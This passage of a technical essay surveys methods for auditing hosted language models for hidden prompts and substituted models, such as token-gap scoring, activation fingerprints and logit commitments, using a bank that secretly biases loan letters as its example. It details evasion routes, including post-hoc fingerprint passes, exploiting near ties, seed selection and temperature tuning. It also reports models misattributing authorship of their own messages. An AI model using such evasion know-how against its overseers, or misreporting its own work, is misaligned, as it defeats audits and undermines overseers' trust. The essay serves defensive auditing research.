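EigenAI still relies on closed NVIDIA libraries for some operations. Alves and colleagues can choose settings that should make the results repeatable and test whether they do, but they can't inspect the code to confirm the order of additions. They plan to replace these libraries with open kernels. Until then, a library update could change the results even if EigenAI's own software stays the same.

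Updates to other software cause the same problem. A new compiler may arrange the same calculation differently, and Vosti's guarantee doesn't extend across compiler versions. The log entry identifies the version of the code, but the auditor also needs a working copy of every configuration the bank has used.

Suppose an applicant challenges a refusal five years later. The bank can cheaply store the weights and container files, but the container doesn't include the GPU or its driver. By then the manufacturer may have stopped selling the chip, and current drivers may no longer support it. The bank could keep a few old machines for audits, disconnected from the network because their software would no longer receive security fixes, but old hardware can develop memory faults like the one EigenAI found.

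The auditor could avoid some of this by finishing all random checks before the bank retires a configuration, but that wouldn't help an applicant who complains later. A library like RepOps might help if its developers kept adapting it to new chips without ever changing the order of additions. These systems are all too new for anyone to know whether developers can keep doing this for years.

### Is exact replay worth the effort?

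Gond and colleagues argue that batch-invariant kernels are hard to sustain in practice because operators need a second set of kernels alongside the fast ones and have to tune it for each model and type of chip. They suggest this may be why companies mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and testing. Vosti shows how much work a stronger guarantee takes. Its engine has about 14,000 lines of code, and the proof needed another 65,000. A large company would have to repeat some of this work for many models, on several types of chip, while its engineers keep changing the software to make it faster.

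Most operators don't have to write batch-invariant kernels themselves, since vLLM and SGLang already include them. AI companies also have their own reasons to develop these kernels. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from them, and rounding differences between the two stages can disrupt training. In one of He's experiments, training without a correction for these differences collapsed partway through, but it ran smoothly when the two stages gave bitwise-identical results. Qin and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for its V4 model.

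An operator can send the decisions that matter to one type of chip instead of making its whole fleet produce the same bits. The auditor then needs only one machine of that type. An operator with several types of chip can keep a small group of verification machines for each, as Alves and colleagues propose.

These replies are convincing for a bank that runs one model on a few identical machines. Even if repeatable inference took 60% longer, the extra computing would probably cost little compared with the loans at stake. They are less convincing for a company that serves millions of chatbot users with large mixture-of-experts models on different kinds of chips. Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers of such services will still have to allow for noise in honest results and use statistics to decide when differences are too large.

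## Comparing outputs when exact repetition fails

If the bank and the auditor can't make their machines agree to the last bit, the auditor has to decide whether rounding explains the mismatches in a letter. Just counting them leaves out useful information. Rounding can easily swap two nearly tied tokens, but a mismatch is hard to explain that way if the recorded token scored far below the one the auditor's machine chose. Token-DiFR, a method Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, measures this difference in score.

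### The score for one token

As in an ordinary replay, the auditor gets the logits by prefilling the recorded text, and the software adds the seeded Gumbel noise, multiplied by the temperature. The score is the gap between the highest sum and the sum for the recorded token:

gap = maxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ) − (ℓᵣ + T × gᵣ)

Here ℓ is a logit, g is the noise, T is the temperature and r is the recorded token. If the auditor's software also picks r, the gap is zero.

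Suppose the letter says "refuse" and the temperature is 1. The table shows the sums for two different seeds.

| Token | Logit | Noise, seed A | Sum, seed A | Noise, seed B | Sum, seed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| refuse | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| refer | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The auditor's software picks "approve" both times, so a simple count records one mismatch for each seed. But the gap is only 0.1 with seed A, compared with 2.8 with seed B.

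The gap also gives a minimum for how much the original run's logits differed from the re-run's. Both runs used the same sampling noise, so with seed B the original logits must have favoured "refuse" over "approve" by at least 2.8 more than the auditor's do, which multiplies the odds of "refuse" against "approve" by at least 16. In the temperature-0 tests by Chu and colleagues, batching rarely changed the chosen token, and the changes tended to occur where the leading logits were nearly tied. Ordinary numerical variation is therefore a much better explanation for the gap with seed A than for the one with seed B.

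Many services filter the tokens before sampling. A top-k filter keeps the k tokens with the highest logits, and a top-p filter keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. If the auditor's filter removes the recorded token, the gap is infinite. A single infinite score would make the average infinite, so the software clips every score at a chosen maximum before averaging over many tokens.

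### Calibration and false alarms

An average score means nothing until the auditor knows what honest runs score. For the bank's letters, the auditor could find out like this:

1. Run the declared model on 10,000 realistic applications, on trusted machines of the kinds the bank uses and under a normal load.
2. Replay each letter on the verification machine and calculate its average score.
3. Sort the scores and set the threshold just below the 100th highest, so that 1% of honest letters exceed it.
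4. Flag any letter from the bank that scores above the threshold.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the bank's 12,000 letters a month would produce about 120 false alarms. If the bank had tampered with 12 letters and the check caught them all, only 9% of the flagged letters would have been tampered with. Setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score cuts the false alarms to about 12 a month but lets more tampered letters through.

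Auditors also need a lot of honest data to establish that a false-alarm rate is very low. If 3,000 honest letters produce no false alarms, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 0.1%.

The auditor also has to decide which machines and programs to accept. Each one adds noise, which raises the threshold, so a dishonest bank would want a long list. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler method. The auditor keeps one reference setup, deliberately disturbs it, for instance by storing intermediate results less precisely, and tolerates as much deviation as the disturbance causes. But any hidden input that changes the average score by less than that will also pass.

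### Tests with altered models, settings and seeds

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters. They used nine configurations of each:

- the reference, which was vLLM on an H200 chip at temperature 1
- four honest variations, which used A100 chips, split the model across four chips, or replaced vLLM with Hugging Face's software
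- four faulty variations, with weights compressed to 4 bits, a cache compressed to 8 bits (FP8), a temperature of 1.1, or the wrong seed

The cache holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens. Each configuration generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. The researchers put the total at about one million tokens per configuration, but their tables of scores cover between roughly 380,000 and 810,000. They used half of the data to calibrate the detectors and half to test them.

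They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. If someone picks one honest batch of tokens and one faulty batch at random, the AUC is the probability that the faulty batch has the higher score. A coin toss gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 |
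|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.695 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

For the two smaller models, the method reliably detected a wrong seed or 4-bit weights within 100 to 500 tokens, and an FP8 cache within about 1,000 to 5,000. It needs this many tokens because a run with a minor fault often still matches on more than 95% of them, which is not far below the rate for honest runs.

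AUC overstates how well a detector performs when false alarms must be rare, because it includes thresholds that would allow too many of them. The researchers therefore also calculated a version of AUC that covers only false positive rates below 1%. By that measure, the result falls from 0.999 to 0.977 for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens, and from 0.979 to 0.718 for an FP8 cache at 1,000 tokens.

The tokens in a batch also came from many different answers, so a 300-token batch is not a single 300-token letter. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for most purposes, which is about 13 to 25 of the bank's letters. They note that such a batch checks the letters as a group, not individually.

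On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap failed to detect two small deviations when several kinds of hardware counted as honest. These were a temperature of 1.1 and a simulated bug that, at 1% of positions, ignored the logits and picked one of the two leading tokens at random. When the verifier and the provider used the same chips and software, the method detected even the smallest deviations within a few thousand tokens.

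Honest runs of this model on Hugging Face's software had an average gap of 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 for weights compressed to 4 bits. The researchers judged this too large to treat as noise and left these runs out of their main results for the model. When they included the runs, they could still detect 4-bit weights, but an FP8 cache became hard to distinguish from honest runs. An auditor who accepts every program said to run the same model may therefore end up with a threshold that misses many deviations.

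Averaging the scores was partly why the simulated bug was hard to detect. The researchers then set every score to zero unless it was high enough to rank in the top 0.01% of honest scores. With this change, the detector separated the buggy runs from the honest ones perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

### Applying the results to hidden prompts

These experiments all changed the model, its settings or its seed, but none added text to the prompt. Later work also appears to contain no controlled test of Token-DiFR with a hidden prompt. The closest evidence is the audit of commercial Llama services, in which two providers with an older system prompt and chat template scored higher than some others. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists a substituted system prompt among the ways a provider might realistically cheat, but relies on a commitment to the prompt, rather than a statistical test, to prevent it.

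The score depends only on the logits, so a hidden prompt that changes them affects it just as a compressed model does. The number of tokens needed to detect compression may not be enough to detect a hidden prompt, because the changes follow different patterns. Compression changes the logits slightly at almost every position. An instruction to sound warmer may do something similar, since it can affect words in every sentence. The secret line about the harbour district is more like the simulated bug, which didn't affect most of the text but occasionally caused a large gap.

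In the original loan example, the secret line lowered the probability of "approve" from 0.73 to 0.27. The logit for "approve" went from 1 above the logit for "refuse" to 1 below it, so the gap can't exceed 2. The decisive word changes in 46 of 100 tampered letters, and the gap is above 1 in 23 of those 46.

For Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one honestly generated token in 1,000 had a gap above 1, not counting the roughly one in 2,000 that the filters removed. If the bank tampered with one letter in 1,000 and the auditor checked only the decisive word, then among 100,000 letters, 23 tampered ones and at most about 100 honest ones would have a gap above 1. A single large gap would therefore give the auditor good reason to investigate, but wouldn't prove that the bank cheated.

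How to interpret a gap depends on the hardware. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on the same type of chip as the verifier, fewer than one honest token in 100,000 had a gap as large as the 2.8 in the example with seed B. When the model ran on an A100 and the verifier used an H200, more than one in 1,000 did.

These rates also come from ordinary chat, where most words are easy to predict. The words that state a loan decision may be harder to predict, so the auditor should calibrate separately on those words in letters generated without hidden inputs.

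A dishonest refusal leaves the strongest evidence when the applicant clearly deserved approval. Suppose the declared model would approve an applicant with probability 0.99, but the secret line forces a refusal. "Approve" then leads by 4.6 before the noise is added, and with the noise the gap exceeds 4.3 in 58% of such letters. On Llama, only about one honest token in 100,000 had a gap that large. If the bank uses a top-p filter of 0.95, the filter removes "refuse" and the gap is infinite. Some honest tokens also fail the filter, probably because they were near its cutoff, so the auditor should also calculate the gap without the filter.

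Karvonen and colleagues found that clipping scores at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores generally works well for detecting compressed models. For Llama, that percentile is a gap of about 0.12, so a gap of 2.8 would count as 0.12 and add 0.0003 to the average of a 400-token letter. Clipping at the 99.999th percentile, which the researchers prefer for rare bugs, would preserve the full 2.8. They recommend running several detectors side by side, which takes little extra computation once the auditor has the logits. An auditor looking for a hidden instruction that targets one decision would want at least one detector for rare, large gaps.

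### Average likelihood and the temperature

An auditor without the seed can still measure how unlikely the recorded tokens are. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over those tokens, where p is the probability the auditor's model gives each one.

Measuring a letter's surprise is a poor way to detect a single changed word. If the declared model gives "approve" a probability of 0.73 and "refuse" 0.27, switching to "refuse" adds 1.0 to the letter's total surprise. The honest average for Llama was about 0.5 per token, so a 400-token letter has a total of about 200. Honest letters would vary by around 18 in either direction if tokens were independent, so nobody could notice an extra 1.0. Without the seed, the auditor knows only that a refusal had a 27% chance, which is no reason to object. The seed would show that this draw should have produced an approval.

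A dishonest operator can also hide broader changes by lowering the temperature. Compressing Llama's weights to 4 bits raised the average surprise of its text from about 0.50 to 0.56. Karvonen and colleagues then lowered the compressed model's temperature from 1 to 0.89, which made it choose likely words more often and brought the average down to 0.46. The detector's performance fell to near chance because it flagged only unusually surprising text. An auditor could also flag unusually predictable text, but the operator could then pick a temperature between 0.89 and 1 that matched the honest average of about 0.50.

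Lowering the compressed model's temperature from 1 to 0.89 doesn't prevent Token-DiFR from detecting it. The model's average gap was 0.04 at temperature 1 and 0.05 at 0.89, while honest runs of Llama stayed below 0.005. The lower temperature makes the text more predictable overall, but it doesn't make the model choose the tokens that the seed requires.

Cross-entropy also depends on what the text is about. A list of consecutive numbers is much more predictable than a list of random ones, even if the model wrote both correctly. But cross-entropy detected the two small deviations on Qwen3-30B-A3B that the average gap missed. It also works when an operator won't share the seed, although it needs 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect some faults, such as compression.

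### Likelihood under a fixed seed

Rinberg and colleagues turn the gap into a probability, the fixed-seed likelihood. For each token, this is the chance that an honest run with the recorded seed would pick it, given the noise expected in honest runs. Rinberg and Karvonen are authors on both papers, so the two methods aren't independent.

Inverse-transform sampling gives the simplest example. In the earlier case, "approve" covered the range from 0 to 0.5, "refuse" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "refer" from 0.8 to 1, and the seed gave a draw of 0.62. Rinberg and colleagues represent the noise by a bell curve centred on the draw and measure how much of the curve lies in each token's range. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the results are:

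| Token | Ordinary probability | Fixed-seed likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| refuse | 0.3 | 0.992 |
| refer | 0.2 | 0.0002 |

"Approve" was the most likely answer before the draw, but once the auditor knows the seed, an honest run would almost never produce it.

For Gumbel-max sampling, the software adds random noise to the logits and estimates how often the recorded token would win. If the noise in each logit has a standard deviation of 0.1 and only "approve" and "refuse" compete, "refuse" would win 24% of the time when it trails by 0.1 and practically never when it trails by 2.8. For samplers too complicated for a formula, Karvonen and colleagues suggest running the sampler about 1,000 times on slightly altered logits and counting how often the recorded token comes out.

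The estimates aren't perfectly calibrated. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also check the token's logit rank before noise is added. They call a token "safe" if its fixed-seed likelihood is high enough, "suspicious" if it fails that test but ranks near the top, and "dangerous" if it fails both.

### How much can hide in honest noise

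Rinberg and colleagues bound how much of a stolen model a thief could smuggle out in normal-looking answers. Suppose the verifier accepts an answer only if its fixed-seed likelihood is at least 2⁻ʳ. The likelihoods of all possible answers add up to 1, so at most 2ʳ answers can pass. By choosing among them, the thief can send at most r bits per answer.

The same reasoning applies to each token. If only one token is acceptable at a position, the thief can't send any information there. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit, and four allow two bits. In the main experiment, a suspicious token counted as three bits because it had to rank among the top eight. A dangerous token counted as about 16 bits, as much as a free choice from the whole vocabulary would allow.

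The researchers tested four models on 500 prompts from real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the thief could send less than 0.5% of the full capacity, or about 0.08 bits per token. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of traffic a day would therefore take more than 200 days instead of one. Inputs of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the results only slightly.

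The slowdown depends on how unpredictable the output is. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, measured a 146-fold slowdown for Qwen3-30B on ordinary prompts, but only a 60- to 118-fold slowdown across six models on prompts chosen to make the output as unpredictable as possible.

Rinberg and colleagues give two figures for the false positive rate that differ by a factor of 100. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. One of their charts shows the rate in per cent and defines it as the share of legitimate tokens flagged as dangerous, so the abstract probably left out the percent sign, and 0.01% per token is the more likely figure.

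Even the lower rate would be too high if the auditor flagged a letter for one dangerous token. In a 400-token letter, a rate of 0.01% per token gives a 4% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms are independent, or about 470 of the bank's 12,000 letters each month. At 1% per token, 98% of honest letters would contain a false alarm. Rinberg and colleagues therefore expect a security team to combine the scores of many tokens before acting on them.

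### What the bound means for a hidden input

The bound limits what leaves the model in its output, so a hidden input can still be as long as a book. For a given recorded input and seed, however, the verifier accepts only the few answers that honest noise could also have produced. If "approve" is the only acceptable token at the decisive position, any hidden instruction that changes it to "refuse" will cause the output to fail the check.

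Rinberg and colleagues assume a trustworthy log and a seed that the attacker can't influence. When the bank is the suspect, the recorded input may be false, but the counting argument still works if the bank had to commit to that input before it learned the seed. If it could choose among 1,024 wordings after learning the seed, it would gain up to ten more bits.

A low limit on hidden bits also doesn't guarantee a fair decision. At 0.08 bits per token, a 400-token letter could hide up to 32 bits, and changing an approval to a refusal takes only one bit.

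The bank could exploit this by calculating the auditor's score itself and using the secret line only when the decision is nearly tied. Suppose the auditor tolerates gaps of up to 0.1 and the declared model approves an applicant with probability 0.73. In about 2% of such letters, the seed gives "approve" a lead of 0.1 or less, and the bank can switch the decision without exceeding the tolerance. If noisy hardware forces the auditor to tolerate gaps of up to 1, the share rises to 23%.

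The auditor could check across many letters whether the changes tend to hurt applicants. With 1,000 such applicants from the harbour district and a tolerance of 0.1, the bank could turn about 20 approvals into refusals. Random noise should turn about as many refusals into approvals as approvals into refusals, so the chance that 20 random changes would all hurt the applicant is about one in a million. A bank that switched only two or three decisions would leave no such pattern.

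Rinberg and colleagues also suggest having the inference server pick by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, when it finds several plausible tokens. The auditor would apply the same rule, so the bank could no longer choose whichever answer it preferred in a near tie. Some mismatches would still occur if the bank were honest, because noise can make two correct runs differ in which tokens count as plausible.

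## Evidence from activations, output statistics and the model itself

If a hidden line doesn't change the words of a letter, a check that compares tokens can't detect it. The line still changes the numbers the model computes while generating the letter. If the bank saved some of those numbers during the original call, the auditor could compare them with the numbers from the re-run.

### How hidden text changes a model's activations

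For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called activations, which it updates in every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens, so the activations for a word at the end of a letter depend on the whole prompt and on everything the model has written so far. The model computes its logits from the last layer's activations.

Suppose the letter starts with "Dear". The declared prompt gives this word a probability of 0.999, and adding the secret line lowers it to 0.998. The seed will almost always produce "Dear" either way, but the activations behind the word differ, as do those behind every later word. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a matching token gives no direct evidence about the calculation that produced it, whereas activations provide a signal at every token.

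Checking activations could in principle expose a bank that showed the model an applicant's medical records after promising not to, even if the model wrote the same letter either way. Whether this works in practice depends on the hidden text. If a hidden line has little effect on the model, it may change the activations by less than rounding does.

Saving all the activations would take too much space. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, calculate that Llama 3.1 70B's last-layer activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would fill 6.7 terabytes. An ordinary hash is small, but a single rounding difference would change it completely, so the bank needs a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the activations change slightly.

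### TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR

TOPLOC keeps only the largest activations, because rounding affects them least. Ong and colleagues compared activations from generation and from a re-run for 2,000 queries. The floating-point exponent, which sets a number's scale, matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations but only 91.5% of all 4,096.

The method works like this:

1. The operator finds the 128 largest activations and notes the position and value of each.
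2. It computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, and sends the coefficients.
3. The auditor runs prefill on the recorded text and finds the 128 largest activations in its own run. It enters their positions into the polynomial to get the operator's values.
4. The auditor counts the exponents that differ and, where they agree, measures how far apart the mantissas are. Too many differences, or differences that are too large, fail the check.

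With only two points, the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose the largest activations are 7 at position 2 and 13 at position 5. The line y = 2x + 3 passes through both points, so the operator sends only the numbers 2 and 3. If the auditor's largest activations are at the same positions, the line gives 7 and 13 for the auditor to compare with their own values. If the original run included hidden text, the auditor might find a large activation at position 6, where the line gives 15. That will probably be far from the auditor's own value. The real version uses whole numbers and remainders, so the polynomial adds no rounding errors.

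Storing a point directly takes six bytes, four for the position and two for the value, while the polynomial needs only two bytes per point. Each fingerprint covers 32 new tokens and takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. The full activations for the same 32 tokens take 262 kilobytes.

Ong and colleagues list an undisclosed system prompt among the threats. They report that TOPLOC detected changed models, prompts and numerical precision with 100% accuracy and no false alarms. Honest runs stayed within the limits even with different GPUs or attention software. But Karvonen and colleagues found that a single threshold for all models misses small deviations such as compressed weights.

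Their own method, Activation-DiFR, uses a random projection. The two sides generate the same random matrix P from a shared seed and multiply the activations a by it:

f = P × a

If P has eight rows, f has eight numbers, however long a is. The auditor computes its own version of f and measures the distance between the two versions, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that random projections approximately preserve distances, so if two sets of activations are far apart, their fingerprints usually are too.

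Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two output tokens, while Token-DiFR, the check based on seeded tokens, needed about 300. Detecting an FP8 cache took about four tokens on Llama 3.1 8B and up to 20 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The operator can save space by fingerprinting only some of the tokens. The table shows how many bytes per token each method needed, on average, to detect an FP8 cache with an AUC of 0.999, computed only over false positive rates below 1%.

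| Model and chips | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 for both runs | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 for both runs | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 for the original and H200 for the re-run | 7.25 | 32 |

Neither method needs a shared sampling seed, which would help with commercial services that don't offer one. But of the two, only TOPLOC has a reported test on changed prompts.

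### Fingerprints computed afterwards

All these tests assume that the operator takes the fingerprints from the run that produced the answer. A dishonest bank wouldn't do that:

1. It runs the model with the secret line and gets a refusal letter.
2. It gives the same model the declared prompt, the form and the finished letter, and processes them all in one prefill pass.
3. It sends the auditor the fingerprints from this second pass.

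The auditor then repeats the calculation from step 2, and the fingerprints match apart from rounding, as they would for any letter. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

They argue that the method is still useful because most cheating on the model is done to save money. A provider that secretly runs a compressed model must also run the real one to get valid fingerprints, so it saves nothing. The bank, however, wants to turn away a whole district, and the extra pass is a small expense for that purpose, since it costs no more than the auditor's own re-run.

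Fingerprints work much better against an employee who edits the prompt but can't change the inference software. The software then records activations from the altered run, which won't match those from a re-run on the logged prompt. Fingerprints might have exposed the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, if xAI had kept such records.

Against the bank itself, the value of a fingerprint depends on what else the bank had to commit to, and when:

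| What the bank commits to | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints, when the auditor asks for them | Run the extra pass only for the calls under audit |
| Fingerprints, before it learns which calls the auditor will check | Run the extra pass for every tampered call |
| A fingerprint for each token as the model writes it | Run both prompts side by side, and copy each token from the secret run into the declared one |
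| The input, then a seed it can't choose, then fingerprints with the answer | Change tokens only where honest noise could explain it |

Earlier deadlines make cheating harder but don't prevent it, because the bank can always run the declared prompt alongside the secret one. Committing to the input and seed restricts the output, because the declared prompt and seed must then produce the recorded tokens. For critical uses, Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both Token-DiFR, which checks the sampling, and Activation-DiFR, which checks the calculation before it.

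### Committed traces of features

Individual activations rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features. It has thousands of features but uses only a few for any one token. Researchers can often tell what a feature responds to, such as place names.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) uses these features as a fingerprint. At each position, the provider records the 32 strongest features and their values. It puts the records in a Merkle tree with hashes of the input and output, and publishes the root with the answer. The verifier then picks random positions, and the provider opens the records for them. The verifier scores the features against reference values from 96 published test prompts, and rejects the session if they deviate by much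 more than the noise expected from an honest provider.

The early commitment is meant to fix a weakness in SVIP, an older scheme in which the verifier requests a fingerprint after receiving the answer. This lets a provider answer users with a cheap model and run the real one only for the fingerprint requests. In Liu's tests, a scheme of this type missed all 11 substitutions, while the version with early commitment detected them all.

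The tests covered three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. For the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, the threshold was 1.509. The best attack used a smaller model that Liu had fine-tuned with full knowledge of the test prompts, and it scored 4.19. Someone who invents the features without running Qwen3-1.7B can't score below 44. For Gemma 2 9B, the best attack scored 40 times the threshold, and the fine-tuning badly damaged the attacking model's ability to predict ordinary text.

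The false alarm rate is less certain. Liu set the Qwen threshold at the highest score among 112 honest runs, so none of those runs could exceed it. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 2.6%. The commitment added 18.5% to the running time for single requests and 2.1% for batches of 32.

All the attacks used a substitute model, and none used a hidden prompt. The reference values come from the published test prompts, not from a re-run of the customer's input, so the scoring is designed to identify the model and not its context. If the bank ran the declared model with a secret line, the features might well pass. An auditor could instead recompute the features on the recorded input, but the bank could then use the same extra pass as before. Liu acknowledges that the commitment doesn't prove the provider computed the features on the input and output it served. In one test, running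 the real model just to produce the commitment took a cheating provider 97% as much time as honest service, so it had almost nothing to gain from using a cheaper model.

### IMMACULATE's commitments to logits

*IMMACULATE* is designed for models whose weights the auditor can't see. As the model runs, the provider records the logits behind each choice, and returns a commitment to them with the answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary user, waits for the answer, and then asks for proof. The provider has to prove four things without revealing the weights:

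- the committed logits and seed lead to the recorded choices
- those choices give the answer that the auditor received
- the reference logits come from the confidential model that the provider committed to at deployment, run at full precision on the same text
- the reported distances between the two sets of logits are correct

The distance is the total variation distance between the corresponding probabilities. On Llama 3 70B, it exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens in honest runs. This rose to 1.7% with FP8 arithmetic and 11% when Llama 3 8B replaced the 70B model. A request fails if the distance exceeds a limit such as 0.1 for too many of its tokens.

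Each check is weak on its own, flagging between 1.3% and 10.3% of FP8 requests and at least 42% of requests to a substitute model. The estimated false alarm rate is below one in 100,000, but this is an extrapolation from only a few thousand requests, none of which caused a false alarm.

Repeated audits can catch a provider that cheats often, even if each check is weak. With 3,000 audits a day, a provider that cheats on a tenth of its requests would almost certainly fail one within a month, even if each check on a dishonest answer succeeded only 1% of the time. A bank that alters one letter in 1,000 is much harder to catch. With the same 1% success rate, about one audit in 100,000 would expose it, which is no higher than the highest false alarm rate the researchers expect.

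Recording the logits reduced throughput by 1% or less. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, but the provider needs them only for the audited requests. The prototype produced the proofs inside a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor, so relying on them requires trusting that hardware.

*IMMACULATE* explicitly excludes attacks that raise the provider's computing costs, which a hidden prompt does slightly by adding tokens. The paper argues that a provider does best by committing to its real logits, but this assumes the provider can't afford to run the declared model, and the bank can. In the published pseudocode, the provider also draws the seed itself and commits to it only after the answer is complete. The bank could therefore run the declared prompt, search for a seed that gives a one-word refusal, and commit to that seed.

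The bank would have less of this freedom if it had to commit to the logits for the decisive word before it learned the draw. It could no longer wait for a near tie and then pick "refuse". It could still shift the logits towards refusal by as much as the auditor tolerates, which would cause about as many false refusals as exploiting near ties. But it would have to shift them in the same direction in every letter, so the auditor would have far more letters in which to notice the pattern.

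### Tests that need no log

An outsider with neither a log nor a fingerprint can still compare many answers from the service with those from a trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues describe two such tests.

Model Equality Testing compares two collections of answers to the same prompts. If they come from the same distribution, an answer from the service should be as similar to the trusted answers as the trusted answers are to each other. The test measures similarity by how many characters or tokens agree, position by position, and then computes

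difference = (similarity within A) + (similarity within B) − 2 × (similarity between A and B)

Suppose each answer is one word, and the similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The trusted copy approves 73% of the time, and the service approves 27% of the time because of the secret line. Two answers from the same collection match 60.6% of the time, and two from different collections match 39.4% of the time. The difference between the collections is twice the gap between these rates, or about 0.42. It would be zero if both approved at the same rate.

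The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer from the service for each prompt, but typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It ranks the service's answer among the local ones by its probability under the model. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so answers that repeatedly rank near the bottom show that the service differs from the local copy in some way.

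These tests are weak at detecting small changes. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the rank-based test can't reliably distinguish a model with 8-bit weights from the original. *IMMACULATE*, citing a 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues, argues more broadly that tests without hardware or cryptographic support tend to fail against providers that adapt, for instance through aggressive compression. A provider can also send only a random share of its requests to another model, which makes the difference harder to detect.

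A hidden system prompt also changes the distribution of answers, so either test could detect one in principle. The comparison by Karvonen and colleagues concerns compression, so it doesn't show how well either test would detect a hidden prompt. The auditor would also have to ask about the right subject, because even ten thousand questions about recipes won't reveal an instruction about the harbour district.

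Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. A user could send the same short prompt every day and track the average log-probability. This takes far fewer requests than comparing whole answers, because each response gives the probabilities directly. A lasting shift would mean that something had changed, such as the weights, the software or the system prompt. The method would miss an instruction that was already there on the first day, because it would be part of the baseline.

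For the bank, the simplest test doesn't need a copy of the model. A regulator could submit 50 pairs of applications that are identical except that one gives an address in the harbour and the other an address elsewhere. At approval rates of 27% and 73%, the bank would approve about 14 of the harbour applications and about 37 of the others. That would be good evidence of discrimination, but not of a hidden input, because the model might have learned the same bias in training.

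### Asking the model

Some hidden inputs, such as the invented remark about the applicant's payslips, are inserted into the model's own earlier turns. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such insertions.

They wrote 1,527 questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way when they were worded seven different ways. They then inserted text arguing for one side into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or an earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its text came from someone else.

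Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that contradicted its preference, depending on where the text was inserted. It never flagged an untampered conversation. Its detection rate was highest for inserted reasoning, and the most effective way of asking raised that rate to 95%.

A model can also reject inserted text without identifying it as inserted. Given a fabricated earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned towards its usual answer in 28% of cases while still attributing the reply to itself. In another 4%, it flagged the insertion but followed it anyway. Across all the models, how well a model detected insertions had almost no connection with how often it resisted them.

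The results were much less consistent for realistic work. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 records of misbehaviour and asked whether it had written the earlier messages, it said no in 88% of cases. They had no comparable records of real misbehaviour by the model, so they couldn't tell how often it would deny writing messages that were its own. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, denied writing almost everything in a set of programming tasks, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to say they had written successful work than failures.

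Some of the apparent skill came from formatting. The researchers' testing software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2 when reloading them. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason to think the messages weren't its own, and removing them substantially changed the results. An operator that formats its insertions carefully wouldn't leave this clue.

Asking the model whether its input contained hidden text is also impractical as an audit. In the original call, the bank controls both the question and the reply, and it could add an instruction to deny any hidden text. In the re-run, the model receives only the recorded input, so it has no hidden text to report. If the log contains every call in a conversation, the auditor can check the earlier turns by comparing each reply in the model's context with the output of the call that supposedly produced it.

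## Recording and replaying whole agent runs

So far, the auditor has checked single model calls. An agent is a program that calls a model many times and lets it act between calls, such as by searching the web, reading files, saving notes or starting other agents. Each result becomes part of a later input, so the bank can't commit to everything at the start and has to log each input as it arises.

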